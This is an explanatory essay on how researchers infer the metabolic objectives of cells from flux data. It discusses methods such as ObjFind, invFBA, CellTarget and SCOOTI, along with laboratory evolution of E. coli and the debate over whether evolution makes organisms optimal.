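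They applied ObjFind to the bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing with and without oxygen. The fluxes differed a great deal between the two conditions but the weights were similar, as one would expect if the bacterium had the same objective in both. When they included growth among the candidates, its weight could be as high as 0.58 with oxygen (9 times the next largest) and 0.68 without (15 times the next largest).

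However, these are the largest weights on growth that fit the data, and smaller ones might fit too. The researchers had already fitted the same data with no weight on growth, by spreading the weights over reactions that draw off building blocks and energy. The similarity between the two conditions is better evidence. It would be stronger still if weights fitted to the data with oxygen predicted the fluxes without oxygen.

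Wen, Papoutsakis and Ierapetritou (2025), in *Optimization-based framework with flux balance analysis (FBA) and metabolic pathway analysis (MPA)*, warn that ObjFind can overfit to particular conditions. In one fermentation example, it reproduced the yields of six products exactly but overestimated hydrogen and carbon dioxide by about 4%.

Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, developed a method called invFBA that maps the whole set of objectives that fit. For any weights, they define a gap:

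gap = best possible score − score of the measured fluxes.

The method finds the weights with the smallest total gap. This is a linear problem, so a computer can solve it quickly, with a guarantee that no other weights give a smaller gap. The method then finds the lowest and highest weight each reaction can have among the objectives that fit. It can also select an objective with few nonzero weights.

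In the capped example, suppose the weights on growth and reserve are non-negative and add up to 1. If the measured split is 6 to 4, every growth weight from 0.5 to 1 has a gap of zero, so the method reports that range. If a small measurement error changes the split to 5.9 to 4.1, a growth weight of 1 has a gap of 0.1. Only a growth weight of 0.5 still has a gap of zero, so the method rules out the true objective.

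Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated *E. coli* maximising its growth. Without noise, the method recovered growth as an objective on all three nutrients they tried. As they added noise, the largest possible weight on growth fell, and at some level between 1% and 10% of the size of the fluxes, the method stopped recovering the original objective. Even without noise, when succinate was the limiting nutrient, maximising succinate uptake fitted as well as maximising growth, since a cell that grows as fast as possible has to take in as much succinate as it can.

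They also analysed *E. coli* from Richard Lenski's laboratory, which has grown twelve populations on glucose since 1988. The measurements covered the ancestor and strains that had evolved for 50,000 generations. Infinitely many objectives fitted each strain, but growth alone fitted none of the strains. The measured fluxes were only one of many equally good sets under each objective that fitted, as with the equal weights in the example.

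The strains fell into two groups by their possible weights on growth and respiration, and these groups matched how much acetate the strains released. The paper reports that strains releasing little acetate had a lower maximum weight on respiration, but it inconsistently interprets them as maximising respiration more.

Zhao and colleagues are careful about reading weights as priorities. In another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, the possible weight on releasing pyruvate was highest around when pyruvate built up outside the cells. They note that the cells may just have been spilling pyruvate they could not process fast enough. The size of a weight also depends on units. Growth is typically about 1 per hour and glucose uptake about 20 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, so equal weights would strongly favour glucose uptake.

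### Cells that make antibodies

Zhao and colleagues' method needs a value for every flux, but a full set is rarely available for mammalian cells. *CellTarget* (Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi, 2026) presents a nested search that can work with only some of the values. The search improves each guess at the weights by calculating how a small change in each weight would shift the predicted fluxes.

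They tested it on Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to make antibodies. The data covered one cell line that produced an antibody and one that did not, each during a phase of rapid growth and a later phase when growth had levelled off. Using a short list of candidate goals, they inferred large weights on growth and antibody production for the producing cells during rapid growth, and a large weight on the amino acid asparagine for the non-producing cells. In the later phase, they inferred large weights on glucose uptake, lactate release and growth for both lines.

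CellTarget's predictions matched the measured fluxes in all four cases. ObjFind did well on the non-producing cells but often failed on the producing ones, and it tended to give every goal the same weight. However, Monteiro and colleagues tested their own reworked version of ObjFind, which doesn't strictly require the fluxes to be optimal for the weights it returns. Its poor predictions are therefore less surprising, and they don't show how well the original would have done.

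A more serious problem is that CellTarget's limits on the fluxes come from the same measurements that the researchers used to judge its predictions. Suppose an analyst measures growth of 6 units and limits predicted growth to between 5.8 and 6.2. The model then predicts growth of 6.2 if the cell maximises growth and 5.8 if it maximises reserve. Both predictions are within 0.2 of the measurement, although the objectives are opposites. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that more precise measurements would help identify the objective by tightening the limits, but in this example tighter limits would bring both predictions closer to the measurement.

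They acknowledge that accuracy depended more on the constraints than on the objective. Longer lists of candidate goals predicted the fluxes no better and spread the weight over more reactions. The choice of network also changed the inferred objective. For the antibody-producing cells during rapid growth, a network of 144 reactions gave large weights to growth, antibody production and uptake of the amino acid glutamine, while a far larger network put most of the weight on glutamine uptake.

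The sign of a weight is another difficulty. Three of CellTarget's four formulas for the objective minimise the weighted fluxes, so a large weight on growth penalises growth, whereas Monteiro and colleagues interpret large weights as priorities.

*Inferring the Metabolic Objectives of Mammalian Cells via Inverse Modeling of Fluxomics* (2025) reports that the main goal of the same type of cell is instead to run ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, the molecule that carries energy. CellTarget's short list of candidates did not include this reaction. When Monteiro and colleagues allowed every reaction as a candidate, reactions that use ATP had the largest weights in some of the later-phase data, so the two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest.

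### Single cells and competing goals

Researchers can measure gene activity in single cells much more easily than fluxes. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring metabolic objectives and trade-offs in single cells during embryogenesis*, use gene activity in a method called SCOOTI. As Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025) explain in *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, SCOOTI calculates the fluxes of an imaginary cell that maximises only one substance, and repeats this for each substance. It then looks for the mixture of these flux patterns that best matches the fluxes predicted for a real cell.

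Without a cap, maximising growth alone gives a split of 10 to 0, and maximising reserve alone gives 0 to 10. A real split of 6 to 4 is therefore 60% of the first pattern and 40% of the second. But a cell that maximised 0.6 × growth + 0.4 × reserve would put everything into growth. So SCOOTI's coefficients describe how a cell divides its resources, but they are not the weights of an objective that the cell maximises.

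SCOOTI correctly separated dividing cells from resting ones. In embryos, it found that some cells were making material for growth while others were making antioxidants, which protect against chemical damage. Sriram Chandrasekaran, who led the work, concluded that "cells cannot do both simultaneously", according to the University of Michigan's *SCOOTI* (2025). The data fit such a limit, but cells at different stages of development may also differ because they have different jobs. To test for a limit, researchers could push cells to grow faster and see whether they make fewer antioxidants. Gene activity is also an imperfect guide to fluxes, since a cell can make an enzyme without using it at full speed.

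Biologists often describe competing goals with a Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. If a cell has ten units of resource to divide between growth and reserve, every split that uses all ten is on the front. A cell that puts five units into growth, three into reserve and wastes two is off the front, because it could use the wasted units to increase either one. Knowing that a cell is on the front tells us that it wastes nothing, but not which goal matters more.

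Lin and colleagues' review describes a study which found that bacteria operate close to, but not on, the Pareto front for growth, ATP production and low total flux. The researchers attributed the gap to a need to adapt quickly when conditions change. This is plausible, but it adds flexibility as a fourth goal to explain why the cells fall short on the other three.

A weighted sum can also miss parts of a front. Suppose a cell can achieve 10 units of growth and no reserve, 10 of reserve and no growth, or 4 of each. All three options are on the front. With equal weights of 0.5, the mixed option scores 4 and the others score 5. Unequal weights that sum to 1 leave the mixed option at 4 and raise one of the others above 5. An inverse method that assumes a weighted sum therefore cannot explain a cell that chose the mixed option, even though this might be the best choice for a cell that needs some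 of both.

### Why a cell should be optimal at all

The methods so far assume that a cell's fluxes are optimal for something. A person may act well by planning towards a goal, but a cell has no intentions, so the optimality has to come from natural selection. Cells differ in how they use nutrients, and they pass some of these differences on to their descendants. Differences that help cells reproduce become more common, so after many generations in the same environment, most cells should have a metabolism close to the best available for reproducing there. Feist and Palsson (2016), in *What do cells actually want?*, therefore treat the objective as a description of how cells change over generations as their fitness improves.

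The argument has had some success in explaining how cells behave. In *Using optimal control to understand complex metabolic pathways*, Tsiantis and Banga (2020) recount how Klipp and colleagues calculated the best way for a cell to run a chain of reactions with a limited amount of enzyme. They found that the cell should switch on each enzyme in turn, as it needs it. This matched patterns of gene activity that biologists had already observed, and later experiments confirmed it.

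Laboratory evolution tests the argument more directly, because researchers know what the cells have been selected for. Harcombe and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which *E. coli* evolved on six different nutrients for 100 to 700 generations. On five of the six, the bacteria stayed at or moved towards the ratio of oxygen to nutrient uptake that flux balance analysis predicted.

Their own results were more mixed. They compared the internal fluxes of evolved bacteria with the predicted optimum in three sets of experiments:

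| Bacteria | Generations | Change relative to the predicted optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of Lenski's populations, on glucose | 50,000 | Slightly further away |
| Seven populations on lactate, a poor nutrient | 900 | Closer |
| Three pairs of populations with a missing enzyme, on glucose | 600–800 | Some closer, some further away |

Selection made the populations on glucose grow 45% faster than their ancestor, but their fluxes were 0.8% less efficient, relative to the best possible, at turning glucose into cell material. This is because selection in a flask favours fast growth, while flux balance analysis usually fixes the rate of nutrient uptake and so can only maximise growth per unit of nutrient. For example, a cell that takes in 14 units and turns 45% of them into growth is less efficient than one that takes in 10 units and turns 50% into growth, but it grows faster, by 6.3 units to 5.

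This may also explain why growth alone did not fit Zhao and colleagues' strains, which came from the same experiment. The bacteria had spent 50,000 generations under selection for fast growth, but the model could represent growth only as efficiency. An inferred objective can therefore differ from what selection favoured, even in a well-controlled experiment.

### Whether every trait is an optimum

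Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They argued that biologists tend to divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best solution to some problem. If one explanation fails, they propose another, or call the trait a compromise between several goals. But a trait may have spread by chance, or developmental limits may have prevented a better one. It may also be a by-product of something else, like the spandrels, or tapering spaces, left over where arches meet under a dome in St Mark's in Venice. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics.

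*E. coli* that evolve on glucose can become worse at using other nutrients. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014) attributes most of these losses to accumulated mutations that damaged abilities the bacteria no longer needed, rather than to a tradeoff with using glucose well.

Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith answered such criticisms in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). In their view, biologists who use optimality models assume, rather than try to show, that selection has made organisms optimal. They use the models to test more specific ideas about the options an organism has, the constraints on it and how a trait affects its reproduction. If a prediction fails, at least one of these ideas is probably wrong, and the way it fails can help to show which.

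Parker and Maynard Smith's defence works well for the laboratory evolution experiments, in which the researchers specified the objective before comparing its predictions with the bacteria. It works less well for inverse methods such as ObjFind and its successors, which choose the objective after seeing the data. This automates the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised, of replacing a goal that does not fit with another that does. The defence applies to these methods only when the inferred objective has to predict something new, such as the fluxes on another nutrient or after the loss of a gene.

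### Cells in tissues and cells in factories

A bacterium's growth is closely tied to its reproductive success, but a human liver cell's is not, because selection acts mainly on the whole person. A liver cell that divided as fast as it could would form a tumour. Most adult cells rarely divide but remain metabolically active. Lin and colleagues note that the brain, muscles and liver together use half of the body's oxygen. The habit of maximising growth in models of mammalian cells is largely a leftover from models of microbes, according to *Genome-scale models as a vehicle for knowledge transfer from microbial to mammalian cell systems* (2023).

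Selection may still have shaped what a liver cell does, since people whose livers work badly tend to have fewer children. But it is a much weaker guide to the cell's objective, because the cell's contribution to reproduction depends on what the rest of the body needs. *Human Systems Biology and Metabolic Modelling* (2019) also points out that a cell's goal can differ between tissues, between cells in one tissue and over time in the same cell. Cancer cells fit the original argument better because they compete with one another inside the body, but Lin and colleagues describe evidence that tumours favour growth when oxygen is plentiful and survival when it is scarce.

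In cells engineered to make a product, the argument from natural selection can give the wrong prediction. A hamster cell gains nothing from the antibody it makes, and making it takes resources away from growth, so selection in the culture should favour cells that make less. The weight on antibody production in Monteiro and colleagues' producing cells reflects what engineers built and chose, not natural selection.

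Engineers sometimes deal with this conflict by removing reactions so that the cell has to make the product in order to grow as fast as it can. A method called OptKnock uses flux balance analysis to choose which reactions to remove. Selection for growth then favours production too, at least until a mutation lets the cell grow as fast without making the product.
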